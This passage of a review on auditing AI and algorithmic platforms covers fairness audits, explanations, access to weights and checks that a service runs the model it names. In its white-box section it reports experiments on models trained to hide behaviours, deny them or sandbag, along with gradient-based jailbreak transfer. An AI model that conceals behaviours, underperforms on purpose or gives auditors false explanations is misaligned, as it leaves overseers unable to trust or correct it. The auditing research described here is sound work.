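The error also affects some practical advice. The paper uses the printed formula to derive a minimum probability of detection. For two cases with δ/τ at 0.5, this minimum comes out at 0.55, about ten times the true probability. Godinot uses the same minimum to argue that an auditor with many queries should choose cases whose labels are almost perfectly balanced between the groups. Under the corrected formula, a larger δ/τ always improves the chance of detection, though a small ratio reduces that chance less when there are more cases.

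Two special cases still hold after the correction. If the labels have no gap, δ is zero and the auditor never detects the manipulation, because moving straight towards the fair surface cannot take the answers further from the labels. If δ equals τ, detection is certain, but this result is of limited use. The ball then only touches the fair surface from outside, so no plausible answers are fair, which contradicts the assumption that the audit was necessary.

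### Why the formula is optimistic

The high probabilities in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the genuine answers could be anywhere in the ball. In many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. With 100 cases, more than 99.99% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius. The formula therefore describes a platform whose genuine model only just passes the plausibility test, so almost any change to its answers makes it fail.

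A platform with a more accurate model can change its answers more without being detected. If its genuine answers are 0.8τ from the labels and δ is 0.5τ, then after it moves to the fair surface, its answers are at most √(0.8² + 0.5²)τ ≈ 0.94τ from the labels. They are still inside the ball, so the auditor never detects the change, although the table gives a detection probability of more than 0.999 for the same ratio and 100 cases.

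An auditor can always use the researchers' formula to calculate a chance of detection in advance, but cannot tell whether the result applies without knowing how accurate the platform's model is.

A lower τ leaves less room for manipulation but increases the risk of failing honest platforms. The researchers suggest starting from the error rate of the best known models for the task, or training several models to see what accuracy they can achieve. The auditor has less control over δ, which depends on the cases in the audit set. Choosing cases to increase δ could make the set unrepresentative and bias the estimate of the gap.

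### How much of the gap a platform could hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. A small neural network predicted whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones, and the researchers measured the gap between men and women. The second, ACSEmployment, contains census data from Minnesota in 2018. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted tree models predicted whether a person had a job, and the researchers compared people recorded as "white alone" with everybody else.

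To simulate manipulation, the researchers used existing methods for making unfair models fairer, and applied them only to the answers the auditor saw. They then measured how much smaller the gap was in those answers than in the genuine ones. Without a plausibility test, the platform could hide 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, which in most cases was all of it.

For the plausibility test, the researchers set τ to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for the task. They gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases. For smiling, the gap that the platform could hide fell to zero as the number of cases grew. For high cheekbones and both models of employment, it stayed above zero even with 5,000 cases.

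More cases reduce sampling error, but they can't remove errors in the labels. If a model disagrees with 15% of labels, the standard error of that figure is 3.6 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.5 with 5,000. A larger sample therefore lets the auditor set the threshold with confidence, but it doesn't help tell a manipulated model from an honest one if both disagree with the labels equally often.

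Godinot suggests the difference between the tasks comes from noise in the labels. People mostly agree on whether someone in a photograph is smiling, so good models make few errors and false answers are easy to spot. People agree much less on which cheekbones count as high. Predicting employment from a few demographic facts is similarly noisy, because people with similar demographics can have different outcomes. Lending is probably closer to the employment task than to smiling, because two applicants with the same income and debts may not both repay.

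The results cover only four combinations of task and model, none involving language models. Honest models disagreed with about 10% to 20% of the labels, depending on the task and the model. The threshold was so strict that an honest platform would have failed the audit if its model was slightly worse than the best one. A looser threshold would have let platforms hide more.

### Honest platforms that fail the test

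An honest platform may disagree with the auditor's labels for reasons other than a poor model. A lender that maximises profit, for example, may reject creditworthy people who want loans too small to be worth the paperwork. If the labels record only who repays, these rejections look like errors. Labels for loans are also incomplete, because nobody can observe whether a person would have repaid a loan they never received. Credit bureau records help only with rejected applicants who borrowed elsewhere.

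A more serious problem arises when a platform has made its model fairer. The researchers point out that finding the best manipulation is mathematically the same problem as finding the best repair for an unfair model. Either way, the platform looks for fair answers that differ as little as possible from its original ones. Suppose one lender repairs its model and uses the new version for everybody, while another shows the repaired version only to the auditor. The two lenders give the auditor the same answers and so get the same results on both tests.

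The paper rules this problem out by assuming that the model customers face is always plausible. That assumption is hardest to defend where the labels reflect past discrimination, as they might if group B had been offered worse terms and defaulted more often as a result. An honest lender that corrected for this would make decisions that differ from the labels, and the auditor could mistake the correction for a lie. The auditor would need some of the decisions that real customers received to tell this lender from a dishonest one.

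## Audits that use explanations, scores or model weights

Labelled cases can help an auditor judge whether the lender's decisions are plausible, but they do not show how its model reaches them. The lender could reveal more by explaining individual decisions, giving the score behind each one, or handing over the model's weights.

### One honest explanation in place of hundreds of queries

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the lender's model uses the applicant's postcode, which can act as a proxy for race. With queries alone, the auditor can send pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and look for a pair that gets different decisions. If the postcode changes the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

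*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that an audit can take a single query if the model is a linear classifier and the lender gives an honest counterfactual explanation. This explanation is the closest application to the auditor's that would get the opposite decision.

For example, the lender might calculate 3 × income − 4 × debts, with both in tens of thousands, and accept applications that reach 10. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000 gets 5, so the lender rejects them. The closest acceptable application has an income of 36,000 and debts of 2,000, which gives exactly 10. Income has risen by 0.6 and debts have fallen by 0.8, a ratio of 3 to −4, the same as the weights. This always happens with a linear classifier, because the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it:

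x′ − x = c × w

Here x is the application, x′ is the counterfactual, w is the list of weights and c is a single number. If the application also includes a numerical rating of the postcode and the counterfactual leaves that rating unchanged, the rating's weight is zero and the model does not use it.

The counterfactual also reveals the cut-off, because it lies on the boundary (3 × 3.6 − 4 × 0.2 = 10). An auditor who holds the 1,000 applications could then work out every decision, and the gap between the groups, without another query. The lender may object that this gives away its model. Yadav and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs could resolve the conflict.

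The saving depends on the declared model class as well as the explanation. If the decision boundary is curved, one counterfactual describes only the part closest to one applicant.

Other kinds of explanation reduce the number of queries by less. An "anchor" is a range of applications around the auditor's own that nearly all get the same decision, such as everyone with an income above 40,000 and debts below 10,000. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries, though in an experiment on census data they more than halved it. For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the sequence of questions that led to the decision. Yadav and colleagues trained a tree with 1,030 nodes on credit data and tested whether it used the applicant's sex. With these explanations, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

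### What users and auditors cannot check

These savings assume that the explanations are true. If every answer and explanation comes from a model other than the one the lender uses, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect this by querying. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test some of them. For example, the auditor can send a counterfactual to the lender to check that it gets the opposite decision, then look for applications closer to the original that also get that decision.

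Checking an explanation can take more tests than the explanation saves. Suppose the lender says 99% of the applications within an anchor get the same decision. To check this figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 18,400 samples by Hoeffding's inequality, whereas random testing for the use of postcodes took 299 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects the platform of lying to ignore anchors and test at random.

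An individual applicant is in a weaker position. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant and explains that their debts exceed half their income. The applicant can confirm that their debts are that high, but cannot see whether the lender rejects everyone with such debts. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that one decision with one explanation is never enough to rule out a hidden reason.

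Several applicants can test a lender's explanations better by comparing their results. If the lender told one applicant that it rejected them because their debts exceed half their income, but it accepted another applicant whose debts do too, the explanation was at best incomplete. The most telling comparison is between two people who get different decisions but differ only in something the lender should ignore, such as their sex.

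Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and swapped sensitive details between customers. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status together changed 4.25% of the predictions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction. Those counts correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% requires only 107 and 1,704. Even 107 pairs are too many for one applicant, and the platform can limit how many queries anyone sends. The test also compares only decisions, so it doesn't use the explanations.

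In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether a large group of users could check the explanations by pooling everything they receive. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region of cases it covers. To test the rule, the group needs decisions about other people in the same region. The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of cases that any explanation covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 decisions will contain about ten relevant cases. If it covers one in a million, the group needs ten million decisions to get about ten.

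The regions can become tiny as the number of features grows. In an example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed, a linear explanation either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. That is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of small tables cover enough cases to check. Their auditor also receives cases at random. An auditor who can write applications could target the region the explanation covers, but would have to know which applications resemble those of real applicants. Even a successful check has limited value, because a rule can match the decisions in its region and still mislead people in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users alone can never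 guarantee that a model deserves trust, and that a third-party auditor needs deeper access.

### Why a score tells an auditor more than a decision

Suppose the lender's model gives every application a score between 0 and 1 and accepts those that reach 0.50. The auditor sends two applications that differ only in postcode, and the lender accepts both. If the lender discloses that one scored 0.71 and the other 0.58, the auditor learns from this single pair that postcode affects the score. With decisions alone, the auditor would have to find a pair in which one application is accepted and the other rejected.

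Scores save even more with language models, which choose each word, or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to write a certain three-word phrase, and the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The phrase then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001. Services usually report logarithms, which the auditor can add:

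ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.05 = −2.30 − 1.61 − 3.00 ≈ −6.91

Without these numbers, the auditor would have to count how often the phrase appears, which is about once in 1,000 answers. To show reliably that a different prompt doubles the phrase's probability to 0.002, the auditor would need more than 20,000 answers to each prompt.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) presents a test of whether a developer has trained a model on private documents that the model was only supposed to consult. The test measures how much a planted trigger raises the probability of a chosen phrase. It uses log-probabilities because the effect is deliberately weak, and counting how often the phrase appears would take many samples.

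An auditor who receives only text can estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly. In an experiment on tracing a model's origins, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) took up to 16 samples for each of three million passages, or up to 48 million in total. These rough estimates were enough because the method needs only an approximate ranking of the probabilities.

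Some audits also require scores from a second model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests which texts a developer used for fine-tuning, and assumes that the auditor can query the model from before the fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* also compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but it needs only the order of the most likely words. It therefore works with whichever kind of score a service returns, although services cut off the list of words at different lengths.

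Many services return no scores. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained log-probabilities for the first word of an answer from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

The auditor must trust that the scores come from the model that makes the decisions. The auditor can partly check this for a chatbot that picks its words at random. If the service reports a probability of 0.30 for a word, about 300 of 1,000 repeated answers should contain it, give or take 28. This check would expose scores that do not match the answers, but it would not detect a service that shows the auditor a different model.

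The lender's scores are harder to check because its decisions do not vary. An acceptance is consistent with any score from 0.50 to 1, so the lender could report 0.71 for both applications without contradicting either decision. Customers would not notice, since they see only whether the lender accepts them. The auditor therefore has the least means of checking the information that a score adds to a decision.

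### The case for access to the weights

An auditor who holds the weights can calculate the scores without relying on the lender. Casper and colleagues argue that access to the weights, activations and gradients also allows much stronger tests. They list which tests each kind of access makes possible:

| Access | Tests that it adds |
|---|---|
| Queries | Test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks borrowed from other models |
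| Output probabilities | Attacks guided by changes in the probabilities |
| Gradients | Direct searches for inputs that make the model fail |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on the intermediate values, study of the internal computation |
| Fine-tuning | Searches for abilities that the model does not normally show |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. If the lender's model is a neural network with 200 inputs, an auditor with the weights can find the most influential input for a given applicant in one calculation. An auditor with only scores would have to change the inputs one at a time, which takes 201 queries, including one for the unchanged inputs. If the auditor could see only decisions, most of these small changes would have no visible effect.

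This is what Casper and colleagues mean when they call many black-box attacks inefficient versions of white-box ones. Language models are harder to attack this way because a word cannot change by a small amount, but researchers have developed gradient-based methods for them too. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack an openly available model, then trying the same text on the closed ones. So an auditor without white-box access can sometimes get part of its benefit.

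Access to activations may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. Queries can reveal cases where it does, but finding none proves little. An auditor with access to the activations can train a small program to detect from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot's answers don't depend on the user's politics, but it isn't conclusive, because a better program might succeed. Even if the program succeeds, the chatbot may not use the information in its answers.

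White-box access also lets an auditor study parts of a system separately. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request because the model has learned to refuse or because a filter blocks the answer. The auditor may not be able to tell which from outside, but the difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

### Objections on security, cost and tailoring

Developers mainly object that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. An AI developer could let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or run the auditors' programs on its own servers and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call the second arrangement "de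 facto white-box" access.

Running the auditors' programs remotely makes the model harder to copy, but some results, such as certain products of weights and activations, could still allow an auditor to reconstruct parts of it. Remote access also brings back some of the reliance on the developer that full access was meant to remove, because the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and returned the true results.

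The expense of white-box audits is a more lasting objection. Le Merrer and Tredan warn that tailoring each audit to its target could be as expensive as sending huge numbers of queries. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need the whole training process, since those with many systems to audit cannot design a separate procedure for each. This objection has less force for an auditor examining one very capable model, where the harm from missing a serious fault could far outweigh the expense of the audit.

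Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. Such limits can lead to what *Position* (2026) calls an "audit gap", in which a rule accepts evidence that assumes more access than independent verifiers can get.

### Whether auditors with deeper access find more

Several experiments have tested how well auditors find a behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and asked four teams who did not know this to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes.

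Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, a version of Claude, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at its hidden behaviour each time. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

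With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. All three used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. The best tool had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which can bring out things it hides when answering as an assistant.

White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model admitted to faults it did not have.

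In some cases, the agent did much better with a white-box tool than with ordinary chat. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in only one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. It found the bias in eight attempts with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15.

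These results suggest that white-box tools don't always help an auditor find more. They are weaker evidence against giving auditors the weights, because the best black-box tools need control over the exact text that the model receives. Anyone who holds the weights has that control, but a commercial chatbot may not allow it. The success rates are also a poor guide to how often auditors would make false accusations, because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed.

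In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ask when white-box tools add anything to what a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. They trained some models to explain their rule accurately, some to give a false explanation, and some without explanations. An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict 90 more. The table shows the percentage it got right with different kinds of help. The last row shows the results of a simple program that considered only decision trees, the type of rule the models had learned.

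| Help in addition to ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient-based tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Knowing that the rule is a decision tree | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when its explanations were honest. When they were false, asking was slightly worse than having no help, while the best gradient-based tool improved results by almost four points. The other types of white-box tool gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that those tools mostly responded to which facts were in the input, whereas gradients showed which facts affected the decision. The auditor of the politically adaptable chatbot faces the same difficulty, because a model can contain information that doesn't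 influence what it does.

Gradients helped most when the agent had little other information. When it had three decisions instead of ten and explanations were false or absent, the best gradient-based tool led by about ten points.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the possible gain in accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that the tool provides about a new decision beyond the earlier answers and the explanation. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most ten percentage points.

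When the explanations were false, the program that was given the type of rule did nearly as well as the best gradient-based tool, even though it had no access to the models' internals and did not use a language model to interpret the answers. In this experiment, a true statement about the model class was therefore almost as useful to an auditor as the weights. However, the rules were short decision trees, and such a statement is most useful for narrow classes like this one.

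The usefulness of a white-box tool can also depend on which fault the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested three white-box tools on medical models with hidden biases. All three helped an AI agent find biases about race, but altering the activations made the agent worse at finding biases about age. These results also may not apply to faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the results of such experiments can vary greatly with how researchers trained the models, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the behaviours they plant may be easier to find than natural ones.

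These experiments test whether an agent can identify a hidden rule or habit. They do not compare methods of forcing a model to fail or of restoring dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, for which Casper and colleagues also recommend white-box access. The case for giving auditors the weights is stronger for those two tasks than for interpretability tools, which have a mixed record so far.

### What the weights leave unsettled

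An auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer serves that model to its users or how the developer produced it. If the lender's model penalises a postcode, the weights reveal the penalty but not whether the lender intended it or used an unrepresentative sample of past loans. To find out, the auditor would need the training data, the code and documents about the lender's choices. Casper and colleagues say that auditors need this information as well as the weights, and that even both together do not guarantee a rigorous audit. An auditor may also need the training data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted work lawfully, since a model's behaviour may not show what it was trained on.

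Finally, an auditor with the weights may still miss a behaviour that a model has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to detect models that deliberately perform below their ability. One team prepared five language models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and another team had to identify which ones. The auditors began with prompts, transcripts and programs that looked for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly flagging all three that did not.

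The auditors did slightly better when the rules let them train the models further, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding it. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors could not treat an improvement as proof of concealment. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for measuring what a model can do, even when nobody can tell whether it was holding back.

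## Technical ways to check what a platform discloses

An auditor who holds a model's weights still can't be sure that the platform uses that model for its customers. The auditor has similar doubts about a declared model class and about every answer the platform gives. Technical checks can remove some of this doubt even when the auditor has no legal power to inspect the platform's servers, but the auditor then has to trust something else, such as a second source of answers or a chip maker.

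### Comparing what auditors and users receive

A platform may answer auditors through a dedicated API (application programming interface), which lets programs exchange queries and answers. Nothing prevents the platform from using one model for that API and another for its public website. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose checking the same cases through both and counting the contradictions in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023).

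Suppose again that the lender reports 25 of its rejections in group B as acceptances. If the auditor can see the decisions that applicants really received, a single contradiction exposes the lender. Checking about 110 of the 1,000 applicants at random gives a 95% chance of finding one. Because the lender benefits from overstating acceptances in group B, the auditor can sample only from the 275 people reported as accepted there, and about 30 checks then give the same chance.

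Real channels seldom match so neatly. A recruitment API might include each applicant's sex, for example, while the public form contains only a name, from which the auditor has to guess. Let p be the probability that the auditor's matching rule correctly predicts the API's record when the platform is honest, and γ the share of cases the platform has altered. The probability of a mismatch is then:

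q(γ) = γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The auditor flags the platform if the number of mismatches exceeds a threshold that matching errors alone would stay within 95% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed sex from French first names with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, an honest lender would produce mismatches in 5.8% of cases, and the lender that altered 25 answers in 1,000 would produce them in 8.0%. The auditor would need about 1,400 comparisons, more than the lender has applicants, to keep the risks of flagging an honest lender and of missing the altered answers at 5% each. Among the reported acceptances in group B, the mismatch rate for the lender that altered answers rises to 13.8%, and about 140 comparisons are enough.

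The researchers simulated such an audit with census data on income. When the platform altered answers at a rate of 32%, an auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries detected the changes 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks, the auditor was certain to detect them, but the published margin of error for the fairness measure was 57%, far too wide to judge fairness.

These figures need some caution because they differ from what the formula above gives. By that formula, a γ of 32% would raise the mismatch rate from 5.8% to 34%, which 127 comparisons would detect almost every time. The paper defines γ within the disadvantaged group but applies it to all comparisons, which may explain the difference. Its formula for the smallest manipulation that lets an unfair platform pass also has an error. Under an 80% rule it always gives a negative number, so a regulator could not use it to plan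 an audit. Ignoring sampling error, the correct value is (0.8 − r)/(1/Y − r), where r is the true ratio of the two acceptance rates and Y is the favoured group's rate.

The auditor still has to trust that the public website treats them like any other user, though rotating network addresses and imitating ordinary behaviour make them harder to recognise. The auditor must also measure p without the platform's help. The researchers prove that a platform that influences p can make the expected errors look large enough to cover its manipulation. A contradiction shows only that the channels differ, and the cause may be a fault, as with TikTok's research interface.

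### Detecting a change of model after the audit

To notice a later change, an auditor can keep a fingerprint of the model, which is a set of inputs and outputs that distinguishes it from other models. Researchers developed fingerprints to help companies recognise stolen copies of their models, and Godinot examines whether auditors could use them too.

The thesis introduces a simple fingerprint that uses only inputs the original model gets wrong. Good models agree on most easy cases but tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the lender's old model is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 applicants and its new one about 80, and they share 30 of those errors. The two models disagree about 120 applicants, so a random query has a 12% chance of revealing the change. A query about one of the old model's errors has a 70% chance. Three such queries have a 97% chance of revealing the change, whereas the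 auditor would need 24 random queries to reach 95%.

Godinot compared this baseline with published fingerprints on image classifiers, allowing each method 100 queries. The table shows the share of copies each method recognised when it wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated models.

| How the copy was made | Simple baseline | Random inputs | Best of four published methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
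| Removing some of its weights | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Training a new model on its scores | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Training a new model on its decisions | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| The same, with an adversarial method | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

These results are less encouraging for auditors than for owners of stolen models, because an owner wants the fingerprint to recognise a copy even after the thief has modified it, while an auditor wants to detect the modification. If the lender fine-tuned its audited model to widen the gap, a method with a perfect score in the first row could report that the model was unchanged. The auditor could instead treat any changed answer as a change of model, but this would also flag harmless updates. Godinot suggests choosing the inputs that matter most to the audited measure.

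Every method in the comparison also needs a threshold, which the auditor sets by simulating the changes they expect, so the method may miss a change nobody anticipated. The auditor also needs the original model to choose fresh inputs. If the auditor only repeats old queries, the lender can store the old answers and return them.

### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Many companies sell access to the same downloadable language models. A company can save money by secretly answering some requests with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways for a customer to detect such substitutions.

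Asking the model its name is unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give another one. Programs that recognise a model's writing style can distinguish between unrelated models about 98% of the time, but when Cai and colleagues tried to tell models from their quantized copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Comparing exact answers with the randomness turned off can show a mismatch even when the model is the right one, because differences in hardware and software can change a word. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models. A single mismatch therefore proves much less here than it would for the lender.

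A model's scores for possible next words are much more sensitive to changes in its weights, though hardware and software also affect them slightly. But in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic, did not return these scores. Other providers could stop returning them, or return genuine scores only for queries that look like an audit.

*API-TAIL*, a test from October 2026, needs only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the problem that honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as more randomness or a penalty for repeating words. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The auditor, who needs a copy of the named model, proceeds in four steps:

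1. Send 200 varied prompts to the service and collect one answer to each.
2. Use the named model to calculate how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would typically write. If the expected surprise is 25 with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual surprise is 41, the answer scores (41 − 25)/5 = 3.2.
3. Find the level of randomness at which the scores average as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
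4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the service if there are more than the named model would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible settings, with a 5% allowance for chance.

The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and the scoring takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. On 26 services that the researchers considered honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings.

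The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous version of the same model running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected this substitute at a substitution rate of 10%, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at a rate of 25% with 200 requests. When another company hosted that version, the test detected it 69% of the time at the 10% rate, so the result depends on how a company runs the substitute as well as on which one it uses. The researchers also identified the honest services partly from the companies' own descriptions, so even the false-alarm rate depends partly on disclosures.

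Earlier text-based tests did much worse under the same conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer from a service with many answers from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank. It avoids special prompts because a dishonest provider could recognise them and send them to the real model. *API-TAIL* calibrated this test to tolerate the same honest settings, which can easily make a test miss real changes, and the calibrated test never detected 10% substitution.

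Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, so outsiders can only check a service against the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used official APIs to check resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not sell them. The study found 17 such resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Of 24 model services, 11 failed a fingerprint check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

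Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match with a different model is evidence of substitution but does not establish which model gave the answers, and that a service that passes one day may use another model the next. Because their method takes the official API as the standard, it can show that a reseller's model differs from the developer's, but not whether the developer serves the public the model that an auditor examined.

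Some services show users only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore tries to identify the model from those summaries.

### Checking a declared architecture against the outputs

An auditor can sometimes use a model's scores to check a statement about its structure. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed how to do this for a language model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to calculate its scores. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) explains the method.

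For each prompt, the model produces a list h of H numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get one score for every word in its vocabulary:

scores = Wᵀh

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 words, but the model computes all their scores from only H numbers. If H were 2, the scores for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the scores for two earlier ones, as long as those two were not multiples of each other. The auditor therefore collects the scores for more than H prompts, puts them in a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In practice the rank equals H.

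Suppose a developer declares a hidden dimension of 4,096 and the auditor collects scores for 5,000 prompts. If the matrix of scores had a rank of 2,048 or 5,000, that would contradict the declaration. A rank of 4,096 would support it, but any other model with the same hidden dimension would give the same result. The auditor also can't use the rank to learn anything about the training data or the number of layers.

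The main obstacle is that few services return a score for every word. An auditor can work around this if a service lets customers raise the score of a chosen word and reports the probability of the top one. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how. The auditor searches for the smallest increase that puts the chosen word on top, which shows how far its score was below the top word's. Narrowing a range of 32 to within 0.001 takes about 15 queries, and the auditor has to repeat this for thousands of words on each of thousands of prompts.

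Developers have a commercial reason to prevent this, because learning the hidden dimension is a step towards copying the model's last layer. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted the ability to adjust scores after researchers published such attacks. In June 2025, OpenAI's API still let users adjust scores and see the probability of the top word, so the method remained possible there in principle. It is uncertain whether it still works on the leading models of late 2026. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* also proposes a defence that slightly disturbs the scores to hide the rank. A developer that adopted it would block auditors as well as people trying to copy the model.

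### Making the owner do most of the evaluation

In the checks described so far, the auditor does nearly all the work. Couteau and colleagues show how to move most of it to the model's owner without requiring the auditor to trust the owner's results. They use interactive proofs, in which one party makes a claim and the other asks questions that would probably expose a false claim.

Suppose the lender claims that it accepts 50% of group B. In the simplest version of the proof:

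1. The auditor chooses a set of applications from group B.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and sends the decisions.
3. The auditor checks that the share of acceptances is close to 50%.
4. The auditor picks a few of the applications at random, evaluates the model on them and compares the results with the lender's.

The number of evaluations needed depends on the tolerance gap, g. If the auditor must pass claims that are wrong by at most 0.01 and reject those wrong by more than 0.06, g is 0.05. Ignoring constants, the auditor then needs on the order of 1/g, or 20, evaluations and the lender needs on the order of 1/g², or 400.

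The lender needs many evaluations because sampling error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The auditor needs fewer because a substantially false total requires many false decisions. To shift the acceptance rate by 0.05, the lender has to falsify at least 5% of the decisions, so each random check has at least a 5% chance of finding a false one. The chance of finding one or more is at least 64% with 20 checks and at least 95% with 59.

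Both numbers are larger with the constants included. If the auditor allows for sampling error as well as lies and limits the risk from each to 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 11,800 evaluations for the lender and 119 for the auditor. An auditor working alone would need about 2,950. The lender therefore runs about four times as many evaluations as an auditor working alone would, and the auditor runs about a twenty-fifth as many.

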